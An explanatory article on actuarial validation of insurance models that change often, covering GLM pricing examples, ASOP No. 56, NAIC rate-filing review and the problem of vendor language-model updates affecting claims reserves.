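# Actuarial model validation applied to frequently updated AI models

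## Insurance models, their validation and the ways a model can be updated

Insurers use statistical models to price policies, set money aside for claims and look for fraud. Actuarial model validation means checking such a model before and during its use. The practice developed for models that stayed in place for a year or more at a time, but many newer models change faster. An insurer can retrain a machine-learning model every month, and a vendor may replace a large AI model that an insurer rents. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, also release new versions often, so insurers' experience may help the people who oversee those developers.

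### From a driver's details to a premium

To price one year's cover for a married driver aged 25, a car insurer uses a model that estimates, from records of past policies and their claims, what such a driver will cost on average in claims. Actuaries often estimate frequency (the number of claims per insured car per year) and severity (the average cost of a claim) separately. They multiply the two to get the expected claim cost, and the insurer adds its expenses and a profit margin to set the premium.

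The usual tool is the generalized linear model (GLM), a form of regression. By 2020 GLMs made up the majority of the predictive models in US car and home insurance rating plans, according to the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a guide for state regulators. The modeller chooses what to predict and which characteristics to predict it from, and software estimates a coefficient for each characteristic. Most insurers work with the logarithm of the expected cost:

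ln(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product:

expected cost = e^b₀ × e^(b₁x₁) × e^(b₂x₂) × …

Each characteristic therefore acts as a multiplier on a base amount. This suits insurance because multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative premium, and because a 10% surcharge for a traffic violation makes more sense than adding $500 to both a $1,000 premium and a $10,000 premium.

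Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, work through a small case. They suppose an insurer with 972 past claims that predicts severity from age and marital status. The software returns a base coefficient of 5.8, a coefficient of 0.1 for each year of age and one of −0.15 for married drivers. For the driver of 25 the calculation runs:

$330.30 × 12.182 × 0.861 ≈ $3,464

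The same formula gives $10,938 for an unmarried driver of 35. These figures are for teaching only. Real expected costs are typically highest for teenagers, fall through the twenties and thirties, and rise again in old age, so modellers shape the age curve to match.

To get from severity to a price, suppose that drivers like the 25-year-old make five claims per hundred car-years. At an average of $3,464 per claim, the expected claim cost is about $173 a year, and an insurer that plans to spend 65 cents of each premium dollar on claims would charge about $266. Individual claims in this example have a standard deviation of roughly $1,900, so one claim is very weak evidence for or against the model.

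### The people involved

An actuary, a professional trained to estimate the cost of uncertain future events, builds the model or answers for its results. An independent validator, who took no part in building it, then looks for faults. For example, Dmitriy Guller, who co-wrote the 2025 revision of *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, reviews pricing models in the risk management group at the insurer AIG.

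The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for what a validator should supply, which is critical analysis by people who have the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The guidance covers banks and sets no enforceable standard even for them, but the three conditions are a fair description of what an insurer's validator needs too.

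State regulators review an insurer's prices from outside the company. Each US state regulates insurance separately, so an insurer justifies its prices to each one in a rate filing. Rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), founded in 1871 and governed by the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The NAIC sets common standards and publishes guidance, but each state decides whether to accept or reject a rate.

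### Model risk and validation

Model risk is the risk of harm from relying on a model that represents its subject badly, or from misusing or misreading a model. This definition follows the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, Modeling*, the US profession's general standard on models. Misuse matters as much as bad modeling. The car insurer's formula might be accurate for family cars and still do harm if someone used it to price delivery vans.

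Validation means checking that a model's output reasonably represents what it is meant to represent, for its intended purpose. One method is a back-test, which compares past predictions with what later happened. Another is to test the model on hold-out data, which the modeller did not use to build it. Goldburd and colleagues give typical splits of 60% or 70% of the data for building and the rest for testing.

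The split between fitting data and test data is necessary because a more complicated model always fits the data used to build it more closely. Past a certain point, the extra complexity captures only chance patterns in those data, and predictions for new customers get worse. Splitting the data at random can weaken the test, because a single storm can produce hundreds of claims and some would fall on each side. The test would then include events the modeller had already used to fit the model. Holding out whole years reduces this problem.

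Even a clean hold-out test can miss losses that appear once a model's prices are on the market. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) describes a small group of customers whom the model prices too low. Because the group is small, its losses hardly affect the average test result. When the insurer starts selling at these prices, bargain-hunters from that group arrive in large numbers. This changes the mix of customers, so the insurer does far worse than the test suggested, even though the pricing formula is the same.

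A validator's conclusion therefore applies to a specific formula used for a specific purpose on a specific kind of business. The formula is the model version, a fixed set of structure, parameters and settings that someone can identify and rerun. In the teaching example, the version consists of the two characteristics, the logarithmic form and the coefficients 5.8, 0.1 and −0.15.

### Five kinds of update

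Insurers update their models because the models' performance declines over time. Chalk and colleagues distinguish two causes. The relationship between a characteristic and its cost may shift, as when phones make young drivers more distracted, or the mix of customers may shift, as when an insurer starts to cover coastal homes that it used to refuse. Both are forms of drift, in which a model performs worse because the world or the incoming data have moved away from the training data. The ways of updating a model to address drift differ greatly in what they leave for a validator to examine.

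| Update | Car-insurance example | Is there an identifiable version? |
|---|---|---|
| New input data for a fixed model | The driver turns 26 and the insurer recalculates the price at renewal | Yes, the existing one |
| Refresh | The insurer re-estimates the age and marriage coefficients on newer claims | Yes, a new one each time |
| Rebuild | The insurer adds vehicle age, or moves from a GLM to decision trees | Yes, a new one |
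| Continuous learning | Software adjusts the coefficients after every reported claim | Only if the insurer saves copies along the way |
| Vendor's replacement of a foundation model | A rented language model that summarises injury claims gives way to its successor | Perhaps at the vendor; the insurer may be unable to identify or rerun it |

**New input data.** In the teaching example, expected severity rises from $3,464 to about $3,828 when the driver turns 26, although no coefficient has changed. The NAIC distinguishes inputs that insurers update at renewal, such as age, driving record and credit information, from those they often fix when the customer first buys a policy, such as the length of time with a previous insurer.

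An input that changes its meaning but keeps its name is a harder problem. Home insurers buy roof-condition scores that vendors derive from aerial or satellite images. Chalk and colleagues warn that if the vendor updates its scoring model, a new score may represent something different from the same score in the insurer's historical records. They also describe an insurer whose data for the "number of stories" field came first from agents, then from a vendor's search of public records, and then from another vendor's satellite imagery. In such cases the insurer's own model version has not changed, but the evidence that supported it no longer fully applies.

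**Refresh and rebuild.** A refresh re-estimates a model on newer data without changing its structure. If the marriage coefficient went from −0.15 to −0.10, the multiplier for married drivers would rise from 0.861 to 0.905, and the rest of the formula could stay the same. A rebuild also changes the structure, the variables or the method. Goldburd and colleagues recommend periodic rebuilds with refreshes in between.

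In practice, the modeller may not know whether an update is a refresh or a rebuild until the software has finished, because modern retraining often selects the variables again. The update is a refresh if the same variables are selected and a rebuild otherwise.

Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measured how much retraining changes a model. They trained models on part of the data from three public car-insurance datasets of about 100,000 to 184,000 policyholders each, then retrained them from scratch on a larger set. They measured the average percentage change in a policyholder's prediction and the change in the model's internal curves, such as the one that relates vehicle age to claim frequency.

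GLMs changed least in almost every comparison. More flexible methods tended to predict better but also to change more, especially where there was little data, as for very old cars. The two measures sometimes gave different results, because shifts in several curves could cancel out and leave a policyholder's prediction almost unchanged. An insurer that compared only old and new prices would miss these shifts.

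The instability depends partly on how the model is retrained. When Côté and Côté started retraining from the old model's predictions instead of from scratch, the average change in predictions fell by 30% to 88% for the two most flexible methods, with little loss of accuracy in most cases. They simulated the update by splitting existing data without regard to date, so the changes they measured came from extra data and fresh tuning. A live update would also reflect any changes on the roads.

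In **continuous learning**, the software updates parameters automatically as data arrive, and nobody approves each version separately. These updates often use only part of the data, which can make the model generalise less well. Côté and Côté left continuous learning out of their experiment and note that frequent changes to a live model may be hard to carry out in an industry as regulated as insurance. An insurer could create versions after the fact by saving a copy every night, but it could inspect each copy only after customers had received prices from it.

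**Replacement of a foundation model.** A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that many users apply to many tasks. The car insurer might rent one from a vendor to read adjusters' notes and pick out claims that involve an injury. If the vendor retires that model and routes the insurer's requests to a newer one, the notes will be read by a model the insurer has never tested, even though the insurer has changed nothing.

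Vendor models were already hard to validate. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may never receive a vendor model's code, data or methodology, but still advises validating the model and continuing to monitor its results. It excludes generative AI from the guidance as too new and too quick to change. If a vendor gives notice that it has changed the model behind a roof score, Chalk and colleagues suggest recording the model version as a variable in the analysis, though they add that this may not be enough. An insurer can rerun its own old GLM indefinitely from a short list of coefficients, but it can permanently lose access to an old foundation model if the vendor withdraws it.

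### The delay between a prediction and its outcome

A saved version of a model can be inspected and rerun, but checking whether its predictions were right takes time, and how long depends on the line of insurance. Damage to a car usually comes to light at once, and the insurer often knows the repair bill within months. A claim for a serious injury can stay open for years because of medical treatment and court proceedings. Long-term care insurance, which pays for a nursing home or help at home, can take decades. A person may buy a policy at 60 and first claim at 85, so the actuary who set the original price may retire before there is enough evidence to judge it.

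Even the short delays are long compared with a monthly refresh. Suppose the car insurer uses a version only during January 2026. The one-year policies sold that month run until January 2027. If the last claims take six more months to settle, the full record of that version is complete in July 2027, when its eighteenth successor is in use.

The delay affects the refresh because the newest claims are the least complete. Actuaries project how recent claims will grow from how older claims grew, and the standard technique is the chain ladder. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) addresses changes in the pace of settlement, for example when an insurer reorganises its claims handling. A pattern fitted to all past years then gets the timing of future claims wrong. The paper's correction uses a single number to speed up or slow down the pattern, without changing the total growth over the observed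 period. An insurer that refreshes its pricing model on last month's claims is therefore partly fitting it to the output of another model, which can also drift.

A validator examines one version of a model, and evidence from real claims about that version may arrive long after the insurer has dropped it. Insurers, their regulators and anyone who hopes to apply their methods to frontier AI need to know how far they can rely on a validation once the model has changed.

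## What professional standards require when a model changes

Under Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 56, the US profession's general standard on models, a change to a model is a reason to consider more checking, but the standard sets no interval for repeating a validation. The actuary responsible for the model decides how much new work each change needs.

ASOP No. 56 has its origins in the late 1990s, when property insurers were using computer models of earthquakes and hurricanes to set rates, and actuaries had to rely on other professionals' work. The Actuarial Standards Board, which writes the US standards, approved ASOP No. 38 for this situation in 2000. It covered only property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies. In 2012 the board set up a task force to write a standard for all types of models. After four public drafts, the board adopted ASOP No. 56 in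 December 2019, effective October 2020. ASOP No. 38 now covers catastrophe models.

ASOP No. 56 applies when an actuary designs, selects, modifies, uses or reviews a model and relying on its output materially affects the person who does so. The standard also covers an actuary who takes responsibility for a model's output without having helped build the model. An actuary who works on a small part of a model is responsible only for that part.

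### Duties and options

In the standard, "should" means that the actuary is expected to take a step and has to disclose any material departure from it in the report. "Should consider" means that the actuary has to think about a step but may decide against it, and "may" means that the step is optional.

| Subject and clause | What the actuary should do | What the actuary may decide |
|---|---|---|
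| Intended purpose (3.1) | Understand the purpose and confirm that the model suits it | Whether to try a range of assumptions |
| Understanding (3.2) | Know the basic operations, major sensitivities and known weaknesses | No options given |
| Models built by others (3.4) | Disclose the extent of reliance and make a reasonable attempt at a basic understanding | Which aspects of the model are appropriate to learn about |
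| Model risk (3.6) | Evaluate it and, if appropriate, take reasonable steps to reduce it | How much to do |
| Testing (3.6.1) | Test enough to ensure that the model reasonably represents its subject | Which tests to use, such as reconciling the output with earlier runs |
| Output validation (3.6.2) | Validate that the output reasonably represents its subject | Which methods to use, such as past results, hold-out data or an alternative model |
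| Review by another professional (3.6.3) | No duty | Whether to seek a review at all |
| Controls (3.6.4) | Use reasonable controls | Whether to rely on other people's controls, if appropriate |
| Documentation (3.7) | Consider preparing and keeping it | How much to write |

Clause 3.6 covers model changes directly. The right amount of risk reduction may depend on whether the model or its operating environment has changed, as well as on the model's purpose, its complexity, the controls around it and the balance between cost and benefit. A change is therefore a reason to do more work, but that work has to be weighed against its cost. The clause does not specify how large a change must be to matter.

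The testing clause also leaves the timing open. It covers a "set of model runs generated at one time or over time", so an actuary could treat several quarterly runs as one set. The closest thing to a timetable is an appendix, not part of the standard, that mentions plans for periodic review. Even when nothing has changed, an actuary who reuses a model should evaluate, where practical, whether inputs carried over from the last run are still appropriate.

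### A quarterly claims model with a vendor's scores

Suppose the car insurer's rented language model now reads the adjusters' notes on each open injury claim and scores the injury's severity from 0 to 100. A claims model combines this score with the claim's age and the payments so far to estimate how much the insurer still has to pay. An actuary signs off on the total, which goes into the insurer's reserves, the money it sets aside for claims. The insurer refreshes the claims model every quarter, and the vendor updates the language model on its own schedule.

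The actuary should confirm that the model is suitable for estimating reserves, since the claims department may have bought its scores to decide which files a senior adjuster reads first. If a vendor update raised every score by ten points, the order of the files would stay the same, but the estimated cost would rise.

The actuary can explain the claims model by reading its coefficients. For the scores, which come from a vendor's model, the actuary must rely on the clause about models built by others. Under that clause, a basic understanding covers the developer's original purpose, the model's general operation, its major sensitivities and dependencies, and its key strengths and limitations. The actuary might learn from the vendor's documents that the model is a general-purpose text model, that it predicts likely words, that it handles unusual abbreviations poorly, and that it is better at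 summarising than at calculating.

That may be enough for the clause, but it could all remain true after the vendor switched to a successor that scores the same notes differently. A basic understanding covers a kind of model, while the reserves depend on the particular version used. Clause 3.4 does not require the actuary to find out which version produced the scores or to have the vendor report changes. But it does require "practical efforts" to comply with the rest of the standard, so the actuary cannot rely on the vendor's documents alone.

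**Reconciliation with earlier runs.** Say the estimate was $40.0 million at the end of March and $44.6 million at the end of June. To explain the difference, the actuary can change one thing at a time:

| Run | Estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March claims, March scores, March coefficients | $40.0 million | |
| The same, but the vendor's current model rescores the March notes | $42.1 million | +$2.1 million |
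| June claims and notes replace the March ones | $43.4 million | +$1.3 million |
| June coefficients replace the March ones | $44.6 million | +$1.2 million |

In this invented case, the largest part of the increase comes from a change the insurer did not make. The actuary can see this only if the insurer kept the March notes and scores. Without them, the $2.1 million would look like worsening claims. The refresh may not correct the problem, because the insurer fits the new coefficients mostly to older claims, which carry scores from the vendor's previous model.

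**Output validation.** The reconciliation explains why the estimate moved, but not whether $40.0 million or $44.6 million is more accurate. To assess that, the actuary should validate the output. One method the standard lists is testing the model against past results. The actuary could have the current language model score the early notes on claims that have since closed, then compare the estimates with what the insurer paid. The notes must be as they stood at the time, since later entries would reveal the outcome. A quicker check is to build an alternative model without the scores and compare the two totals. Both methods are optional under the standard.

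**Review and controls.** The actuary may ask another qualified professional to review the work, but doesn't have to. The Federal Reserve recommends this kind of independent challenge to banks. Reasonable controls are required, though the examples are again in the non-binding appendix. They include a process for managing changes, a check that a rerun gives the same output "if the model allows", and plans for continued access to vendors' products. The insurer can do all of this for its own claims model. For the language model, the actuary may have to rely on the vendor's controls and must judge whether that is appropriate.

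Any documentation should let another actuary in the same field assess whether the work was reasonable. For this model, that would mean keeping the notes, the scores, their dates and the vendor's name for the version. The signed report should disclose the model's purpose, its material limitations and how far the actuary relied on the vendor.

### What gives the standards force

The standards bind actuaries personally, because Precept 3 of the profession's Code of Professional Conduct requires them to ensure that their work satisfies the standards. An employer's instructions do not exempt them, so the actuary in the example has a professional reason to refuse to sign if the insurer will not pay for adequate tests.

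Under Precept 13 of the code, an actuary who knows of an apparent, material and unresolved breach by another actuary must report it to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD), unless the report would break the law or reveal confidential information. William Hines, who chaired the ABCD in 2025, wrote in *Rethinking Risk in a Connected World* (2026), an issue of the profession's US magazine *Contingencies*, that a suspicious result generally does not amount to knowledge of a breach, and that an actuary may need some insight into the process behind it. The two actuaries can often settle the matter by talking. Hines also warned that confidentiality can be a convenient but improper excuse for silence.

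These conditions matter for models that change often. An outside actuary might notice a jump in the insurer's reserves, but could not tell from the total that nobody had reconciled the June run with the March run. Colleagues would know, but they have the most to lose by reporting it.

The ABCD investigates complaints and can recommend discipline, but the actuary's membership organisations decide whether to impose it. In August 2026 the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) suspended a member for one year over a valuation of retirees' medical and life insurance benefits. The actuary had copied a deficient two-page template from a retired employee who was not an actuary, and had used a four-month average of prescription claims as if it were a full year's cost. The disciplinary committee found breaches of several standards, including ASOP No. 41 on actuarial communications. ASOP No. 56 was not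 among them, but the case shows that actuaries are still responsible for checking methods they inherit.

Such cases are rare. The figures below come from the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities* for 2023, 2024 and 2025, each published the following year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for guidance | 119 | 96 | 114 |
| New complaint cases | 14 | 6 | 19 |
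| Complaint cases closed | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Recommendations for discipline | 1 | 1 | 2 |

From 1992 to 2025, the ABCD recommended discipline 61 times and answered 2,056 requests for guidance. The Academy alone has 21,000 members. Of the 24 complaint cases open during 2025, three included an allegation that work failed to meet an ASOP, and none included an allegation of failure to report under Precept 13.

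The figures show that actuaries use the ABCD far more for advice than for discipline. In 2025, 31 of the 114 requests for guidance concerned Precept 13. Others concerned using Microsoft's Copilot and other AI tools in calculations, pressure from managers to sign defective rate filings, and orders to use software that might not comply with the standards. An actuary who gets confidential advice before signing may avoid a breach that would never have reached the disciplinary process.

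The figures cannot show how often actuaries comply, because the ABCD acts on complaints and adverse information and does not inspect a sample of models. Two recommendations for discipline in a year could mean that nearly everyone does careful work or that most careless work goes unnoticed. The ABCD's published examples for 2025 name several standards but not ASOP No. 56, so actuaries can learn little from them about how much testing a changed model needs.

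An insurer's appointed actuary provides further accountability by giving regulators a signed opinion on the insurer's reserves. The opinion accompanies the annual statement and identifies the actuary by name. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Comment Letter to NAIC Blanks (E) Working Group* stresses that the opinion is much narrower in scope than the full statement. In the example, the insurer would refresh its claims model four times between one opinion and the next. The appointed actuary would have good reason to examine the version used for the year-end reserves, but less reason to examine the three before it. By signing, the actuary takes responsibility for an opinion on the reserves at one date, but does not certify the model for the following quarter.

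### Revisions for AI

The Academy's president, Tricia Matson, argued in the same issue of Contingencies that existing standards already cover AI. ASOP No. 56, the modeling standard, applies to AI models as it does to others, ASOP No. 23 governs the data, and ASOP No. 41 requires enough information in the actuary's report. The Actuarial Standards Board seems to be in no hurry to change ASOP No. 56, which is absent from its *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* and from the revisions it named when it released its 2025 annual report.

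The Actuarial Standards Board is rewriting ASOP No. 41 and published a third draft, with an expanded section on disclosures, in March 2026. *Comments on proposed ASOP No. 41 revision (Third exposure draft)* (2026) lists 21 responses. Kent (2026), responding for the Academy's Casualty Practice Council, questioned a proposed disclosure that depends on whether two reports belong to the "same assignment". The phrase could mean a corrected report that replaces a faulty one, or next year's report on the same company. Kent accepted the disclosure for replaced reports but called it too great a burden for recurring work. Most reports on frequently updated models are recurring, so if the disclosure covers only replaced reports, a model could change every quarter without triggering it.

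Canada may amend its actuarial standards to address AI directly. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Review of the Standards of Practice* (2026), a notice of intent dated May 26, outlines possible revisions on the use of AI, on which the institute seeks feedback. A parallel revision on bias also has no public draft yet. According to Insurance Portal's *Actuaries asked to comment on bias considerations*, the institute asked for comments on the bias revision by October 15, 2026, and the Canadian standards board aims to publish a draft by the end of January 2027 and have final standards in effect by May 1.

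International guidance comes closest to addressing the problem of changing models. The International Actuarial Association's *IAA Papers to Support Responsible AI in Actuarial Practice* contains three papers on the governance, testing and documentation of AI. The testing paper recommends continuous testing and monitoring for as long as a model is in use, whereas ASOP No. 56 ties testing to the model runs that someone will rely on. The governance paper also covers risks that arise after deployment. These papers are guidance, and an actuary who ignores them does not breach a US standard.

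In the UK, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries used case studies to review how its members use data science and AI, and asked how its standards and guidance could continue to support them. It had also issued a risk alert on AI in September 2023. In August 2026, Australia's Actuaries Institute added a technical paper on adopting AI, according to its *Data Science and AI Professional Standards and Guidance*. Most of this work has produced advice, and there are not yet binding rules on how to handle a new model version.

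### Principles or fixed tests

The main argument for broad principles is that they outlast particular techniques. The US board started with a task force in 2012 and finished its modeling standard seven years later. If the standard had prescribed tests for the models of 2012, some of those tests would have been out of date when they took effect. The duties to understand a model, test it and disclose its limits apply to language models, even though few insurers had one when the standard was finished in 2019.

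Principles also suit a profession whose models serve very different purposes. While drafting ASOP No. 56, the Actuarial Standards Board removed a clause on margins, the amounts actuaries add to estimates for caution. Some purposes require margins and others rule them out, so the clause could not give clear guidance to everyone. A compulsory back-test would have the same problem, because some lines of insurance take much longer than others to produce outcomes.

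The main argument against principles is that two actuaries can do very different work and both comply. Suppose two actuaries sign for the quarterly claims model. The first reads the vendor's documents, compares the June total with the March total, finds the increase plausible given last year's payments and discloses the reliance on the vendor. The second rescores the old notes, traces the $2.1 million to the vendor's update, builds an alternative model and brings in a reviewer. Both have tested the model, validated its output in some way and made the disclosure, but only the second knows that the vendor changed the reserves.

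If the reserves turned out wrong, the ABCD could find that the first actuary's testing was not "sufficient". But that finding would come after the harm, if at all, and the standard gives little help in predicting it. Kent asked for a practice note on how one actuary should appraise another's work, arguing that "reasonableness is in the eye of the beholder."

The board could reconcile the two arguments by keeping the choice of technique open but requiring a few steps whenever a model or one of its components changes. The actuary would record the version, run the old and new versions on the same cases where both are available, and explain the difference. These steps would work for a GLM as well as for a language model. They would also have forced the first actuary to find the $2.1 million or disclose that the comparison was impossible.

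## How regulators review a rating model and its replacement

Professional standards let the actuary decide how much to test a changed model. When the model sets prices, a state regulator can also examine it and ask for evidence that the actuary chose not to produce. Regulators have a detailed method for reviewing one version of a rating model, and they repeat much of it for each replacement. This is practical if an insurer updates its model once a year, but hard to keep up if it updates every month.

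### The legal test and the filing systems

State laws typically forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate is unreasonably high for the cover, and an inadequate one is too low to pay for claims and expenses. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if two customers with the same risk profile are charged differently for the same coverage, as Michael McKenney of the Pennsylvania Insurance Department explained in the minutes of the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025). The task force is a group of state regulators that handles actuarial questions about home, car and similar insurance. An insurer may generally charge teenagers more than 40-year-olds, because teenagers cost more in claims. Some states also prohibit particular variables, such as education or occupation.

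The filing system determines when the regulator sees a new rate. States use five main types:

| System | When the insurer may use a new rate |
|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the regulator approves it |
| File-and-use | After filing it, without waiting for approval |
| Use-and-file | At once, if it files within a set period |
| Flex rating | Without approval if the change stays within a set band |
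| No file | At once, with no routine filing |

Gennady Stolyarov, who represented Nevada at the same meeting, said regulators have essentially the same authority to act against unfair rates under any of these systems. The legal wording dates from 1971, before insurers had predictive models, but Stolyarov saw no need to change it. The filing system therefore affects when regulators review rates more than which test they apply. Timing matters more when models change often, because under use-and-file a regulator might not object to a version until customers have paid its prices and the insurer has replaced it.

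### Reviewing a single version

Suppose the car insurer files its GLM, with its multipliers for age and marriage, in a prior-approval state. The reviewer can use the NAIC's 2020 white paper, which sorts the information a regulator may need into four levels.

| Level | When the reviewer needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | Data sources, type of model, handling of missing data, statistical tests of each variable |
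| 2 | To continue with all but the most basic models | The formula with its coefficients, stability over time, effect on renewal premiums |
| 3 | If concerns remain after levels 1 and 2 | A rational explanation for each variable, the software version |
| 4 | If serious concerns remain | Variables the insurer considered and dropped, access to the modellers |

The white paper is guidance, and each state decides which questions to ask. The NAIC estimated that insurers should already hold more than half of the listed information. About a quarter would take minimal extra analysis, and another quarter would take deeper work. The review may be harder for regulators than for insurers, since many state departments have no in-house actuaries or little money to hire outside ones.

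The reviewer starts with the data. Insurers often build one model on claims from many states, so the reviewer asks whether those claims are relevant to the reviewer's own state. Hurricane losses, for example, should affect prices only where hurricanes can occur. The insurer should explain how it handled missing values, duplicates and unusually large claims. It should also disclose whether the modeller looked at the validation data before training was complete, because a modeller who has seen that data can tune the model to pass validation.

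If another model supplies an input, such as a credit score, the reviewer asks for that model's vendor and version. The NAIC recommends reviewing this sub-model in the same way as the main one. That review goes further than ASOP No. 56 requires of an actuary who relies on a vendor's model.

Reviewers next examine the p-value the insurer reports for each variable. This is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong by chance if the variable had no real effect. Reviewers usually question values above 5%, but a low value can also mislead if the insurer tested many variables. In the NAIC's example, an insurer tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. If none had any effect, about one would still be expected to score that low. The insurer may say at Level 1 how many variables it tried, but the list of rejected variables is at Level 4, so a reviewer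 with no serious concerns may never see it.

Finally, the reviewer checks how the model's output became a price. The software in the teaching example produces a multiplier of 0.861 for married drivers, but the insurer might choose to use 0.90. It must then justify the difference, especially if the adjustments affect one group of customers more than another. The filed plan should let the regulator recalculate a customer's premium, though this may be impossible if the regulator cannot get inputs such as credit and driving-behaviour scores.

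### Questions about the replacement

The first review should cover what happens as the model ages. Under item B.4.g of the white paper, the reviewer asks how the insurer tested the model's stability over time. A storm, for example, could distort both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. The reviewer may also ask what the insurer did to delay obsolescence, how it measures the rate of obsolescence, and when it plans to update and eventually replace the model.

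The NAIC considers obsolescence a risk even for a new model built on recent data. It also warns reviewers against treating all instability as a fault. If new safety technology reduces the number of crashes, a model that gave the same results as before would be wrong.

Item B.4.g is the closest the white paper comes to asking for a maintenance plan, but it is a Level 2 item, and the answer describes what the insurer intends to do. The white paper sets no maximum age for a model and does not say how much deterioration should lead to a new filing. It calls for insurers to document "major changes" and share them with regulators in a timely way, but does not define "major".

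Now suppose the insurer files the refresh that moves the marriage coefficient from −0.15 to −0.10. Items B.5.a to B.5.d cover the comparison with the old model:

| Item | What the reviewer looks for | Level |
|---|---|---|
| B.5.a | Why the new model is better, and what changed in its data, assumptions, calculations and parameters | 2 |
| B.5.b | Whether the new model separates cheap from expensive customers better, measured by the Gini coefficient | 3 |
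| B.5.c | What the insurer learned from a double-lift chart, which compares the predictions of the two models | 3 |
| B.5.d | Which variables the insurer added or dropped, and why it dropped them | 2 |

Insurers that kept a usable copy of the old model can answer these questions more easily, since it is hard to show an improvement over a version that nobody can rerun. B.5.d also saves time, because the reviewer can concentrate on variables that the state has not seen before. For the marriage refresh, both lists would be empty, so the reviewer could spend the time on why the discount for married drivers had shrunk.

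The white paper allows an insurer to justify a replacement model by showing that it predicts better or by giving an "other sufficient reason", which might be a change in the law or the loss of a data source. The second option is useful when a refresh improves accuracy too little to measure reliably.

A model can predict better overall and still cause sharp price increases for some customers. The insurer therefore reprices its current policies under the new plan and reports the spread of increases and decreases. The NAIC calls this a disruption analysis. The analysis should show the largest changes in dollars and percentages and give enough information to explain them to individual customers.

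In the marriage example, the multiplier for married drivers rises by about 5.1%. If married drivers pay 60% of all premiums and the insurer lowers its base rate to keep total premiums the same, their premiums rise by about 2.0% and unmarried drivers' premiums fall by about 3.0%. On a $1,000 premium, a married driver pays about $20 more and an unmarried driver about $30 less.

Frequent updates can make this analysis misleading. Suppose twelve monthly refreshes each raise the price for married drivers by 2%. A married customer who renews once a year would face all twelve increases at once, a rise of about 27%. If each filing compared the new version only with the one before, none would show an increase above 2%. To see the full effect, the regulator would need to compare the new version with the one that priced the customer's previous policy.

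The NAIC says in its guidance on sub-models that earlier approval may reduce the extent of a review but does not guarantee continued approval. The law may have changed, or later claims data may have undermined the model's results. The reviewer should also check that the model in use is the one the state approved. For a vendor's score, this check depends on the vendor keeping accurate version numbers.

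### Tree-based models

The 2020 white paper covers GLMs in detail. The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) added questions for random forests and gradient boosting machines. Both combine many decision trees, each of which sorts customers through a series of splits, such as whether a driver is under 25. A random forest averages the predictions of trees built on random samples of the data, while a gradient boosting machine adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

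A tree-based model has no short list of coefficients to read, so the reviewer asks for the settings used to build it and the reasons for choosing them. The settings include the number of trees, the minimum amount of data in each final group, and the depth, which is how many splits can follow one another. The NAIC considers a depth of eight or more extremely high. For gradient boosting, the reviewer also asks for the learning rate, which limits how far each new tree can move the predictions. Values up to 0.20 are common.

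The NAIC calls tree-based models "notorious for overfitting", so the insurer should show results on both the training data and the test data. Sample records with the model's output move up from Level 4 for GLMs to Level 2 for tree-based models. The accompanying documents should be complete enough for someone to reproduce the price for any hypothetical customer.

Regulators ask almost the same questions about old and new tree-based models as they do about generalized linear models (GLMs), but the questions are harder to answer. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), an insurers' trade group, pointed out that no tree in a new model corresponds to a particular tree in the old one. The reviewer therefore cannot compare the models factor by factor and has to compare what they do.

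At Level 1 in the appendix, the insurer supplies a plot of how each variable relates to the predicted cost. If the insurer also supplied these plots for the old model, the reviewer could spot the offsetting shifts that Côté and Côté found, which a disruption analysis alone could miss.

### What counts as a new model

The NAIC also employs staff who review models for states that ask for help. Under their checklists, published with the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), a model counts as a refresh rather than a new model only if the insurer has already filed an earlier version with that state for review and the new version uses the same data sources, variables and modeling assumptions.

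The marriage update is a refresh under this definition. It would become a new model if the retraining software dropped a variable or the insurer switched to another data source. A change in how the vendor calculates a roof score is harder to classify, because the insurer could truthfully say that its data source and variables were the same.

The distinction saves the insurer little work, because the GLM checklist has no shorter list for a refresh. The insurer supplies the usual information, plus the earlier filing number, a description of the differences and an explanation of how it assessed the improvement. The double-lift chart and a description of how often the insurer will validate the model against new data both matter for frequent updates, but the checklist marks them as only "sometimes needed".

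Insurers must also guarantee that they will keep the modeling data for at least seven years. An insurer that refreshes a model monthly would eventually hold 84 datasets for it. Storing them may be cheap, but each must stay linked to the matching version of the model, or the insurer could not reproduce an old price.

Arizona's insurance department (DIFI) takes a similar approach in its February 2024 *Predictive Modeling Checklist*, which covers both new and modified models. For a modified model, the insurer says whether it is a refresh or a rebuild and gives the filing numbers of earlier versions. It then answers all the standard questions and a further section on revised models. That section calls for double-lift charts, a list of material changes, histograms of the effect on current customers and a marked-up copy of the rating tables. For the car insurer, the marked-up table would show 0.861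 struck out and replaced with 0.905.

Arizona therefore gets more information about an update than about a first version. This makes sense for an occasional rebuild, when a reviewer has to understand both the new model and the change. For a monthly refresh, the reviewer might need little more than the marked-up table and the histograms, but the insurer would still have to answer the other questions.

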